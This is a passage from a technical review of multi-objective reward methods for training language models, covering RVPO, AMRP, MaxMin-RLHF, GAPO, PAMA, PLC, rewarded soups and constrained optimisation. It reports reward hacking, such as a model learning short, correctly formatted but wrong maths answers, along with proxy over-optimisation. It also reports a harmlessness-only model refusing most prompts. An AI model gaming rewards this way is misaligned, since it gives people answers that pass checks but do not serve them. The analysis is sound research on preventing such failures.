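They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric of 5 to 17 criteria, and a language model judged the answer on each one. On HealthBench, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.254 with RVPO and 0.207 with GDPO, averaged over five training runs. An earlier abstract by Montero and colleagues gave 0.261 and 0.215. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the two methods' scores differed by two questions, with one run each.

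The results depend heavily on $k$. In single runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, raising $k$ from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final HealthBench score of 0.204, but starting from 1 instead of 0.5 gave a score of 0. GDPO finished at 0.026 and the hard minimum at 0. Montero and colleagues picked the 0.5-to-2 schedule from this comparison and used it unchanged for the other two sizes. They therefore didn't tune the schedule on the 14-billion-parameter model, although they tuned it on the same benchmark.

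GDPO was also at a disadvantage because it treated optional criteria as essential. The rubrics give essential criteria a weight of 1 and optional criteria a weight of 0.3, but multiplying a pass/fail score by 0.3 before normalisation has no effect. When Montero and colleagues applied the weights after normalisation, GDPO's final score rose from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above RVPO's 0.204. The small difference between the two methods means little with only one run of each, but GDPO's earlier collapse may have come partly from the ineffective weights.

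Normalising first also changes what "lowest" means. If 15 of 16 answers meet a criterion, the one that fails gets a normalised score of about −3.9. If only one answer meets it, each of the 15 that fail gets about −0.26. RVPO therefore penalises an answer most for failing a criterion that the others meet, and only slightly for failing one that nearly every answer fails. If all 16 fail, they all get 0, so the criterion does not separate them.

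### Diminishing returns above a standard

Comparing each score with a fixed standard avoids this problem. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose a reference answer that is good enough and replace the raw reward with

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the probability that a labeller would prefer the answer to the reference. The transformed reward is the logarithm of that probability. A small rise in the raw reward increases the transformed reward by about 95% as much when the answer scores 3 points below the reference, but only about 5% as much when it scores 3 points above.

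Suppose labellers would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their raw rewards differ by 2.3. With a KL penalty of weight 1, training to the optimum on the raw reward multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01. Both answers are already very good, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell them apart, so most of the tenfold shift could be an amplified error.

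To combine several qualities, they add the transformed rewards. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the sum is the logarithm of the chance that an answer is good on every quality, if the judgements are independent given the prompt and answer. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards have the same total, 4.39, but the products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum favours the balanced answer.

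The independence assumption doesn't change the order here. The first answer is good on both qualities at least 80% of the time and the second at most 45%, no matter how the two judgements depend on each other. The assumption is more of a problem when two rewards measure nearly the same thing. If the developer accidentally includes the same test twice, an answer with a 50% chance of passing it gets a combined score of 25%.

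Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They counted an answer as a success if a larger, held-out reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum beat the best of nine weighted sums at every distance from the starting model. They attribute its advantage close to the starting model, where there is little over-optimisation, to the better combination rule. Further away, the weighted sum's success rate fell and the gap grew much larger.

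The transformation also helped when policies were trained on one reward at a time, with no second objective to neglect. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness reward increasingly wrote their answers as lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness reward kept telling users to see a therapist, doctor or other professional. Both habits were much weaker with the transformed rewards, because an answer that is already good enough gains little extra reward from them. The held-out reward model learned from the same comparisons, so it may share some of the labellers' biases, but a separate PaLM 2 judge also preferred the policies trained on transformed rewards in these tests.

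The developer still has to choose the reference score. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues based it on canned refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, they estimated the score that 85% of the starting model's answers fall below. If the reference is too low, the model stops improving early, and if it is too high, the transformation does almost nothing. Using 0 as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw reward, since a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

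### Changing the weights during training

A developer can also keep the weighted sum and change its weights during training. Yuan and colleagues designed such a method after seeing a fixed sum fail in maths training. Each answer could earn up to one point each for accuracy, format and length, with equal weights. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2.

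The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers. These earn 2 points, twice as much as a correct answer that fails on format and length. It is hard to recover from this because GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the model samples. If every problem were equally hard, the chance that all eight answers in a group were wrong would have risen from about 9% to 47% over those five steps. All the answers in such a group get the same accuracy reward, so that reward can't favour any of them.

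Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking. All three rewards measured what they were supposed to measure, so the fault lay in how the sum combined them. Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), tracks a running mean $\mu_i$, standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and recent change $\Delta_i$ for each reward. It computes three signals from them:

$$S_i = \mathrm{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big), \qquad V_i = 1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}, \qquad P_i = \mathrm{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i),$$

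where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means and $\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \log(1+e^z)$, a smooth function that is always positive. The shortfall $S_i$ is large when a reward lags behind the others. The volatility $V_i$ is large when its scores vary a lot relative to their mean, and the progress signal $P_i$ is large when it is stuck or falling. AMRP multiplies the three signals and rescales the products so that the weights average 1.

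For example, suppose 10% of answers are correct, 95% pass each of the other two tests, and none of the rewards is changing. With the default settings ($k_s = k_p = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$), accuracy gets a weight of 2.87 and the other two get 0.07 each. A tidy, short, wrong answer now gets a reward of 0.13, and a correct answer that fails the other tests gets 2.87.

Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP with equal weights and with DRBO, a method from 2025 that adjusts weights using one signal at a time. One version of DRBO favours the rewards with the lowest scores and the other favours those that have recently improved most. The results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three maths tests, were:

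| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal and fixed | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO, lowest score | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| DRBO, recent improvement | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Only AMRP made the model more accurate than it was before training. The AMRP model also had the lowest average of the four trained models, because on hard problems it often reached the 3,000-token limit before finishing its answer. Calling AMRP better therefore assumes that accuracy matters most. That is a reasonable judgement for maths, but equal weights don't reflect it.

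A developer could prioritise accuracy directly with fixed weights. Weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other objectives gave 45.92% accuracy, better than equal weights but still below the untrained model. A heavier fixed weight on accuracy might have closed more of the gap. The algorithm also mattered. Equal weights gave 52.54% with GDPO and 54.34% with PPO, compared with 57.24% and 57.79% for AMRP.

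These are single runs, and the reported settings were the best of those tried. Average accuracy with other settings ranged from 54.45% to 59.09%, well above the 37.53% for equal weights under GRPO. One of the three tests, AIME, has only 30 distinct problems, so AMRP's six-point lead over the untrained model there is about two problems.

In a second task, which involved no such trade-off, models answered questions from retrieved passages, with one reward for correctness and one for citations. Under equal weights, one answer cited the document that named the right person, Rob Davies, but described a government department instead of naming him. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMRP raised correctness from 37.42 to 65.72 and citation quality from 81.00 to 85.39. In a third task, on open-ended requests, the gain was about half a point. The same reward model supplied the training and test scores for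 that task, so the result can't show whether AMRP reduced proxy exploitation.

### The worst-served group of people

The same idea applies when the separate scores belong to different groups of people. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ and then optimise for whichever group is doing worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

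An algorithm called expectation-maximisation alternates between estimating which group each set of preferences belongs to and refitting each group's reward model, so nobody needs to label the groups in advance.

Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrate the problem with film reviews. Most of their labellers wanted positive text and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted concise text and didn't care about tone. A model trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored concision. They also prove a lower bound on how far such a model falls short of the best model for a given group. The bound is higher for smaller groups and groups with more distinctive preferences.

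Max-min training needs scores that are comparable between groups. In the college-application example, mentioning the Pell Grant lowers each well-off user's score by 1 and raises each low-income user's score by 10. If both groups start at 0, the lowest group score is −1 with the mention and 0 without it, so the max-min rule leaves the grant out. If well-off users start at 5 and low-income users at 0, the lowest score is 4 with the mention and 0 without it, so the rule includes the grant. The choice therefore depends on the starting scores, which preference comparisons don't reveal.

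The minimum is also taken over each group's average, so a policy that alternates between very positive and very concise text could score well without writing anything that pleases both groups. Group size doesn't affect the minimum, so if the algorithm mistakes a few erratic labellers for a group, their reward counts as much as any other group's and may control training. *MPO* (2025) also notes that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable, and that training several reward models before reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation.

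### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

All of these methods need someone to specify the objectives, or at least to find the groups. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, learn the separate dimensions from ordinary comparisons. They use an existing type of reward model, the General Preference Model, which represents an answer by several pairs of numbers, one pair per dimension. To compare answers $i$ and $j$ on dimension $l$, it computes

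$$s_l(i,j) = b_i a_j - a_i b_j,$$

where $(a, b)$ is an answer's pair for that dimension. Swapping the answers reverses the sign. Unlike a single score, this can represent circular preferences. If three answers' pairs are evenly spaced around a circle, each answer beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors.

For each dimension, the training method, GPRL, averages an answer's margins over the other answers in its group. It then normalises each dimension and adds the results with weights that depend on the prompt. A monitor tracks each dimension's share of the variance in the unnormalised scores, on the theory that a policy exploiting one dimension will produce answers that differ mainly on that one. When the shares drift too far from their starting values, the controller lowers the weight of the dimension whose share has grown and strengthens the KL penalty.

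Suppose three dimensions start with a third of the variance each and one later reaches 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. The drift, measured by KL divergence, is 0.46, above the default threshold of 0.2. At full strength, the controller's first correction would multiply the dominant dimension's weight by 0.18 and the other two weights by 1.41 each.

Umer and colleagues object that earlier multi-objective methods "optimize a scalar combination per policy", which the policy can exploit just as it would a single reward. The objection is fair, but GPRL's advantage is also a weighted sum. They prove that GPRL favours a balanced policy over one that exploits a single dimension if the weighted losses on the other dimensions exceed the weighted gain on the exploited one. This is true of any weighted sum. If the gain is larger than the losses, GPRL favours the exploiting policy until the controller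 changes the weights.

The experiments support the method better than the proof does. Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPRL's length-corrected win rate was 56.51%, against 41.92% for GRPO with an ordinary reward model, and its answers were shorter (1,600 tokens against 1,893). With one dimension instead of three, the win rate was 44.21%, so most of the gain came from keeping the dimensions separate. Keeping all three but normalising them together lowered the win rate from 56.51% to 52.34% and lengthened the answers to 2,104 tokens.

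The controller made little difference at first but added 3.67 points after three passes through the training prompts and 8.65 after five. Without it, performance declined as training continued, much as it does when a single reward is over-optimised. The evidence comes from one starting model, one set of comparisons and mostly automated judges. GPRL also cannot protect a quality that the preference model doesn't represent, and the learned dimensions are unlabelled, so developers have to work out what each one measures.

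### When the lowest score is wrong

A low score can mean that the model is neglecting an objective or that the reward is faulty, and AMRP does not distinguish between the two. In the maths example, it gave accuracy a weight of 2.87 because 10% of answers passed and that rate wasn't changing. A broken checker that passed one answer in ten at random would get the same weight, because its low mean, high variability and lack of progress would all raise it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AMRP does not check whether the rewards are valid.

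RVPO is less exposed to a judge that is merely harsh, because subtracting the group's average removes any error that lowers every answer's score equally. Random errors do not cancel in this way. Montero and colleagues tested them with the 3-billion-parameter model by flipping the judge's marks on one criterion, choosing a position in the rubric that was consistently weak. They measured the criterion's share of the influence relative to an equal split:

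| Marks on the chosen criterion | RVPO | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| A quarter flipped at random | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| Half flipped at random | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| A quarter of passes changed to fails | 1.06 | 1.17 |

When half the marks are flipped, the judge's marks are random, yet the hard minimum gave the criterion more than twice an equal share of influence, and RVPO gave it 19% more than an equal share. HealthBench scores changed by at most 0.008 in any of these tests, so the extra influence did no measurable harm. A developer who already knows that a reward is unreliable can also give it a smaller weight after normalisation.

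Those errors were independent between answers, so the policy had nothing to learn from them. Errors that depend on something the policy can control are more dangerous. Suppose two sound rewards score an answer at 0.9, and a faulty safety reward scores it at 0.1 because it lacks a disclaimer. The safety reward has a third of the influence in an equally weighted mean, but 96% of the influence in a soft minimum with $k = 5$, so training pushes almost three times as hard towards adding disclaimers.

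The effect reverses when the faulty reward is too high. If a trick raises one score from 0.9 to 1.5 while two others stay at 0.6, the mean rises by 0.2 and the soft minimum by only 0.02. Wang and colleagues' transformation reduced this kind of exploitation. Montero and colleagues tested neither kind of exploitable error.

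## Pareto methods and what they guarantee

A rule that favours the lowest score still sets a trade-off between objectives. Pareto methods try to avoid unnecessary trade-offs by looking for changes that improve some objectives without making others worse. Some researchers call this "Pareto regularisation", but the term has no settled meaning. It can refer to correcting each training update so that it doesn't sacrifice one objective for another, or to training a family of policies along the Pareto front and choosing between them later. Related work treats reward and closeness to a reference model as the two objectives. All of these approaches can bring a policy closer to a Pareto front, but only the one defined by the scores used in training.

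### An update that improves both objectives

A gradient lists how fast an objective rises as each of the model's parameters increases. Suppose a model has only two parameters. The first controls how specific its instructions are, and the second controls how much cautionary text it adds. For questions about blocked drains, the helpfulness score has a gradient of (1, 0), so more specific instructions raise it and cautionary text doesn't affect it. The harmlessness score has a gradient of (−2, 1), so more specific instructions lower it and more cautionary text raises it.

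Adding the two rewards also adds their gradients, which gives an update of (−1, 1). Each objective changes at a rate equal to the dot product of the update and that objective's gradient, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Harmlessness rises at a rate of 3, but helpfulness falls at a rate of 1. The total still rises, so training on the sum makes this update even though it reduces helpfulness.

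The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, looks at every weighted average of the gradients and picks the shortest:

$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m}\;\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i\nabla J_i(\theta)\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1,\;\;\alpha_i\ge 0,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $J_i$ is the average score on objective $i$. In the example, the best weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the update is $0.7\,(1,0)+0.3\,(-2,1)=(0.1,\,0.3)$. Helpfulness and harmlessness now both rise at a rate of 0.1.

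If the shortest average has length zero, no small step improves every objective, and the policy is "Pareto stationary". Every policy on the front is Pareto stationary, but a stationary policy may be well short of the front, for example at a poor local optimum. A policy is also stationary if one objective has levelled off, even when another could still improve a great deal. MGDA stops there because putting all the weight on the flat objective gives an update of length zero.

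### GAPO: rescaling the gradients

A milder version of the same problem slows MGDA down before it stops. If two gradients are at right angles, with lengths of 0.1 and 1, MGDA raises both objectives at a rate of only about 0.01, although the second could rise a hundred times faster on its own. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, address this by dividing each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$ before finding the shortest average. Their method, GAPO, lets the objective with the longer gradient improve faster. Applied to the drain example, the rules give:

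| Rule | Update | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 |
| MGDA | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | (0.05, 0.22) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | (0.02, 0.14) | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With two objectives and $p=1$, the shortest average is always the midpoint, so GAPO gives the two gradients equal length and averages them. A variant, P-GAPO, uses weights chosen by the user instead of searching for the shortest average, which removes the guarantee. With weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness, helpfulness in the example falls at a rate of 0.52.

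Storing a full gradient for each objective takes a lot of memory. Li and colleagues therefore calculate the weights from the gradients of the model's last layer, so the guarantee of joint improvement covers only that layer. They trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 comparisons labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. The trained models' scores on test prompts from the same dataset were:

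| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 | 2.06 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | −1.12 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 2.92 |
| Weighted sum, weights adjusted in training | 6.93 | 6.08 | 6.50 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 6.64 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 7.70 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 7.24 |

The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts. MGDA was barely better than the adjusted weighted sum on these prompts and worse on those from HH-RLHF, where it averaged 9.56 and the weighted sum averaged 10.45. GAPO did best on both sets.

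These scores come from the same reward models that Li and colleagues used in training. As an independent check, they also had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the untrained model's, using 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. GPT-4o rated GAPO with $p=1$ highly on both qualities and clearly preferred it to $p=2$. The reward models' scores on HH-RLHF did not show this difference, as the two versions scored almost equally (11.19 and 11.23).

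*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a related correction to methods that learn from preference pairs without a reward model. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that training converges to points where no small step improves every objective. These objectives measure how well the model fits the recorded comparisons, so the guarantee does not protect against bias in the labels.

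### PAMA and PLC: combining advantages

Another way to save memory is to work with advantages, which are single numbers, instead of gradients with billions of entries. For ten objectives and ten billion parameters, MGDA's search for the best weights takes about $10^{12}$ operations, according to He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*. Their method, PAMA, needs about ten. (The model still has to compute an ordinary update afterwards.)

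PAMA minimises an upper bound on the length of the combined gradient. The bound is the size of the combined advantage times a factor that doesn't depend on the weights, so PAMA only has to find the weighted average of the advantages that is closest to zero. This average is the smallest advantage if all are positive, and zero if some are positive and some negative. PAMA also sets negative advantages to zero before combining them. This again amounts to taking a hard minimum, because PAMA reinforces an answer only if the answer beats the baseline on every objective, and then only by its smallest advantage.

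He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, but the proof treats the policy as a single probability. Suppose three equally likely answers have advantages of (2, −0.5), (−0.5, 2) and (−1.5, −1.5). Shifting probability from the third answer to the other two improves both objectives. But applying PAMA's rule to each answer separately gives all three an update of zero, so the policy doesn't change.

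The PAMA experiments used models ranging from GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, to LLaMA-2, with 7 billion. Each experiment combined a reward for length with one for positive sentiment, humour or harmlessness. PAMA raised both rewards more steadily than a fixed weighted sum or a version of MGDA that needs less computation, which lowered both humour and length in one experiment. However, the scores came from the training rewards, and a reward for writing as much as possible is a poor measure of quality. Kim and Seo's policy, for example, earned more for length while its score from a stronger reward model fell. The PAMA experiments therefore show that the method can raise two proxies together, but not that the answers got better.

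Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that methods like MGDA are too cautious. A better policy may lie beyond a valley, where one objective has to get worse for a while before everything improves. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), reduces the penalty for a loss on one objective if the others gain. It multiplies the advantage $A_k$ on objective $k$ by

$$m_k = \begin{cases} 2\,\sigma(-S_{-k}/\tau) & \text{if } A_k<0 \text{ and } S_{-k}\ge 0,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

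then adds the results using the developer's weights. Here $S_{-k}$ is a weighted sum of the other advantages, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the leniency switches on. With two objectives, $S_{-k}$ is just the advantage on the other one. If the advantages are 2 and −1 and $\tau$ is 1, the loss counts for only 24% of its size. If $\tau$ is 0.05, the best of the five values that Tan and colleagues tried, it counts for almost nothing.

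PAMA and PLC therefore treat mixed answers in nearly opposite ways:

| Advantages | Weighted sum, 50/50 | PAMA | PLC, 50/50, $\tau=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| (2, −1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| (1, −2) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (−1, −2) | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

The third row is worrying because PLC reinforces an answer whose loss is twice its gain. This happens because the multiplier depends on the other objective's gain, not on the size of the loss. If the objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness, PLC can encourage an answer that is slightly more helpful and much more harmful. Tan and colleagues expect the gains to shrink as training converges, which would restore the full penalty, but they concede that the reduced penalty could last a long time.

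PLC needs a separate baseline estimate for each objective but no separate gradients. Tan and colleagues trained Llama models with about 1 and 8 billion parameters on two public conversation datasets. They scored the results with the training reward models and with a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as judge. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, the judge gave the larger PLC model an average of 7.49, compared with 7.03 for GAPO.

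### POPR: moving along the front

Liu, Kong and Zhang, in *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)*, use the term "Pareto regularization" itself. Their method, Policy Optimization via Pareto Regularization (POPR), appeared in a short paper at the AAAI conference in 2026 and trains robots. A language model writes several simple reward functions, and the robot first learns a policy with equal weights on all of them. The algorithm then fits the weights to people's comparisons and moves the policy towards the new trade-off, using

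$$g_{\text{total}} = \nabla_\theta J_\pi(\theta) - \lambda_{\text{pareto}}\,\mathrm{ParetoExplore}(\theta).$$

The first term comes from an ordinary training algorithm and pulls the policy towards the new weights. The second is a direction tangent to the Pareto front at the current policy, and $\lambda_{\text{pareto}}$ sets its strength. Suppose a robot arm scores 8 for speed and 5 for smoothness, and the best policy under the new weights scores 6 and 7. Ordinary retraining might pass through a policy that scores 6 and 5, which is worse than both the starting policy and the target. Following the front would instead pass through a policy that scores roughly 7 and 6.

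Moving from one point on a Pareto front to another always lowers at least one score, so the paper can't be literally right that the tangent is a safe path that avoids doing worse on any objective. At best, the term prevents losses on one objective that bring no gain on another.

The experiments used four simulated manipulation tasks: unlocking a door, opening a window, opening a cabinet and picking up objects. POPR roughly matched the success rate of an expert-designed reward on the door and window tasks and beat it on the cabinet task. Success rate is a better test than the training rewards because it measures whether the robot completed the task. None of the three baselines was POPR without the Pareto term, so that term's contribution is unclear. The experiments involved no language-model policies and did not test for reward hacking.

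### Families of policies

A developer can also postpone the choice between objectives by training policies for many different trade-offs. The direct method is to repeat all of the training for each set of weights, which soon requires a lot of compute.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, need only one run per reward. They start each run from the same model, then average the parameters of the resulting specialists:

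$$\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2.$$

The user can choose $\lambda$ after training by trying several values on sample prompts. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks could easily produce nonsense, but the method assumes that the averaged model scores at least as well as the average of the specialists' scores. For example, if the specialists score 8 and 2 for helpfulness, a half-and-half mixture should score at least 5. Rame and colleagues found that this held across their experiments. They attribute it to the shared starting model, which keeps the specialists' parameters close together.

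Hypervolume is a common way to compare whole fronts. With two objectives, it is the area of the region that the front dominates, measured from a chosen point with poor scores. A front with points at (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), measured from (0, 0), has a hypervolume of 6. Rame and colleagues instead measured the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower was better. When they trained LLaMA-7B to summarise news with one reward for completeness and one for factuality, repeated training with different weights did better than the soups, scoring 0.340 against 0.367. On Reddit summaries, the soups did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186.

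Rewarded soups did worse than in Rame and colleagues' language experiments when Li and colleagues averaged a model trained only for helpfulness with one trained only for harmlessness. The Pareto fronts from weighted sums and from P-GAPO completely dominated the soups. This may be because one of the two averaged models refused most prompts, while many of the reward models in Rame and colleagues' experiments measured roughly the same thing.

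Rame and colleagues prove that if the soups cover the front, one of them is optimal for any user whose values are a weighted sum of the proxies. They scored most tasks with the training rewards. The exception was image captioning, where they trained specialists on two measures of overlap with human captions and found that mixtures consistently beat the specialists on other measures. All the measures compare captions with the same human examples, though, so they may miss the same faults. Rame and colleagues accept that proxies can be hacked and claim only that soups could reduce the effect of some badly designed ones.

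Two other methods build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage. MODPO, from *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), adds a margin to the DPO loss to account for the other objectives. The developer sets the weights before each run and repeats the run with different weights to trace a front. According to the paper, MODPO is equivalent in theory to RLHF with a weighted sum but takes less compute in practice. It therefore aims at the same trade-offs and has the limits described earlier. The experiments used at most three objectives and did not include maths or long conversations.

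MO-ODPO (Gupta et al., 2025) trains a single model to handle many trade-offs by writing the reward weights into the prompt. The model produces two answers, and the one with the higher weighted reward is treated as preferred for DPO. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the first wins by 0.78 to 0.62, but with equal weights the second wins by 0.65 to 0.60. The model therefore learns to answer differently depending on the weights in the prompt.

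If one answer in a pair is better on both objectives, it wins whatever the weights, so the model learns nothing about trade-offs from that pair. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce MO-ODPO with LLaMA-2-7B, in which the policies for different weights stayed close together. More training improved them slightly but didn't spread them out. The comparison used rescaled reward scores, and the paper proposes a competing method, so an independent replication would be useful. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) infers suitable weights from each prompt instead of having the user choose them.

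### Reward and likelihood as the two objectives

*Towards Pareto-Efficient RLHF* (Lee and Lim, 2024) applies Pareto optimisation to ordinary RLHF with one reward. The two objectives are the reward and the likelihood of the text under a "behaviour model", which can be the starting model but is often a different one. The method, reward dropout, generates sentences with the behaviour model and adds each sentence's reward to the logarithm of its likelihood. It then trains only on the sentences with the highest totals.

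In one experiment, a small GPT-2 model learned to write negative reviews from sentences generated by the much larger OPT-6.7B. The sum of its reward and likelihood scores rose from 0.644 without dropout to 0.938 when training ignored the lowest-scoring 80% of sentences. Ignoring a random 80% gave 0.618. Among measures of similarity to reference texts, which were not part of the training objective, BLEU rose from 0.106 to 0.143, but ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, fell from 0.216 to 0.181. Reward dropout helped only slightly when the goal was harmlessness. Lee and Lim say that their theory doesn't guarantee convergence to a policy on the Pareto front.

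Reaching this kind of front would not prevent over-optimisation. A policy past the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve has a higher proxy reward than one at the peak but is further from the starting model, so neither dominates the other and both can be on the front.

### The front of the proxies

The same gap between proxy and true value affects every method in this section. In the drain example, MGDA's update of (0.1, 0.3) slightly increased how specific the instructions were and added more cautionary text. Both scores rose by 0.1. Now suppose the scores overrate cautionary text. In reality it makes answers harder to use, so true helpfulness has a gradient of (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). It also prevents only half as much harm as the harmlessness score assumes, so true harmlessness has a gradient of (−2, 0.5) instead of (−2, 1). The same update then has these effects:

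| Objective | Change in proxy | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Harmlessness | +0.10 | −0.05 |

MGDA's guarantee holds, but the answers are worse in both respects. With the true gradients, it would have returned (−0.2, −0.4), almost the opposite direction.

Dominance depends on how the objectives rank policies, so the proxy and true Pareto fronts are sure to match if each proxy ranks every policy exactly as its true objective does. Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that this condition is demanding when a policy's probabilities can vary continuously. Even a small proxy error can lead to a policy that is off the true front.

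Leaving out a value causes a different problem. The result can be on the true Pareto front and still neglect that value completely. In the earlier example, attributes $a$, $b$ and $c$ shared a budget of 3, and a proxy that ignored $c$ led to the allocation (1.5, 1.5, 0). This allocation is on the true front because raising $c$ would mean taking something from $a$ or $b$. Every other allocation that spends the whole budget is on the front for the same reason.

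Hypervolume has the same limitation when researchers calculate it from proxy scores, because a family of policies that exploits both rewards gets a larger hypervolume than one that doesn't. Tan and colleagues report that PLC's hypervolume on one dataset was about 32% larger than that of RiC, a method that writes target rewards into the prompt, but that figure doesn't show how much of the improvement was real.

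Their comparison between reward models and the DeepSeek judge is more informative. These are the scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies (the published labels for the two single-reward policies seem to be swapped, so the table identifies them by their scores):

| Policy | Helpfulness: reward model | Helpfulness: judge | Harmlessness: reward model | Harmlessness: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 1.91 | 5.79 | −1.23 | 8.47 |
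| Harmlessness reward only | −0.35 | 3.57 | 1.12 | 8.71 |
| Rewarded soup | −0.68 | 4.03 | −0.09 | 8.33 |
| RiC | 1.42 | 4.41 | −0.10 | 8.56 |
| GAPO | 1.72 | 5.18 | −0.33 | 8.87 |
| PLC | 1.93 | 5.71 | 0.18 | 9.28 |

The policies rank in nearly the same order on both measures of helpfulness, but not on the two measures of harmlessness. The policy with by far the highest harmlessness reward came third in the judge's harmlessness scores, behind PLC and GAPO. The judge also gave the policy trained only for helpfulness a slightly higher overall average than GAPO, 7.13 against 7.03.

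The judge is a language model, and its scores varied widely between prompts. The table also compares finished policies, so it can't show whether raising the harmlessness reward during training made any of them worse. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that without a standard way to test trade-offs, it is hard to tell whether a policy has reached the intended front or overfitted its proxy rewards.

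## Reward thresholds and constraints

Pareto methods look for good trade-offs but don't guarantee that any score reaches a particular level. A developer who needs a guarantee can train the model to maximise one quantity while keeping the others within fixed thresholds. A threshold can set a minimum for a property such as safety, or it can stop training from pushing a reward so high that it no longer tracks quality.

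### How training enforces a threshold

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of situations, actions and a reward. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The constrained version adds further rewards with thresholds:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_0(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi) \ge b_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,N,$$

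where $J_i(\pi)$ is the policy's average on reward $i$ and $b_i$ is the threshold. The usual approach gives each constraint a weight $\lambda_i$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_0(\pi) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\big(J_i(\pi) - b_i\big).$$

Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy on the weighted sum, using the current multipliers as weights, and then adjusts each multiplier:

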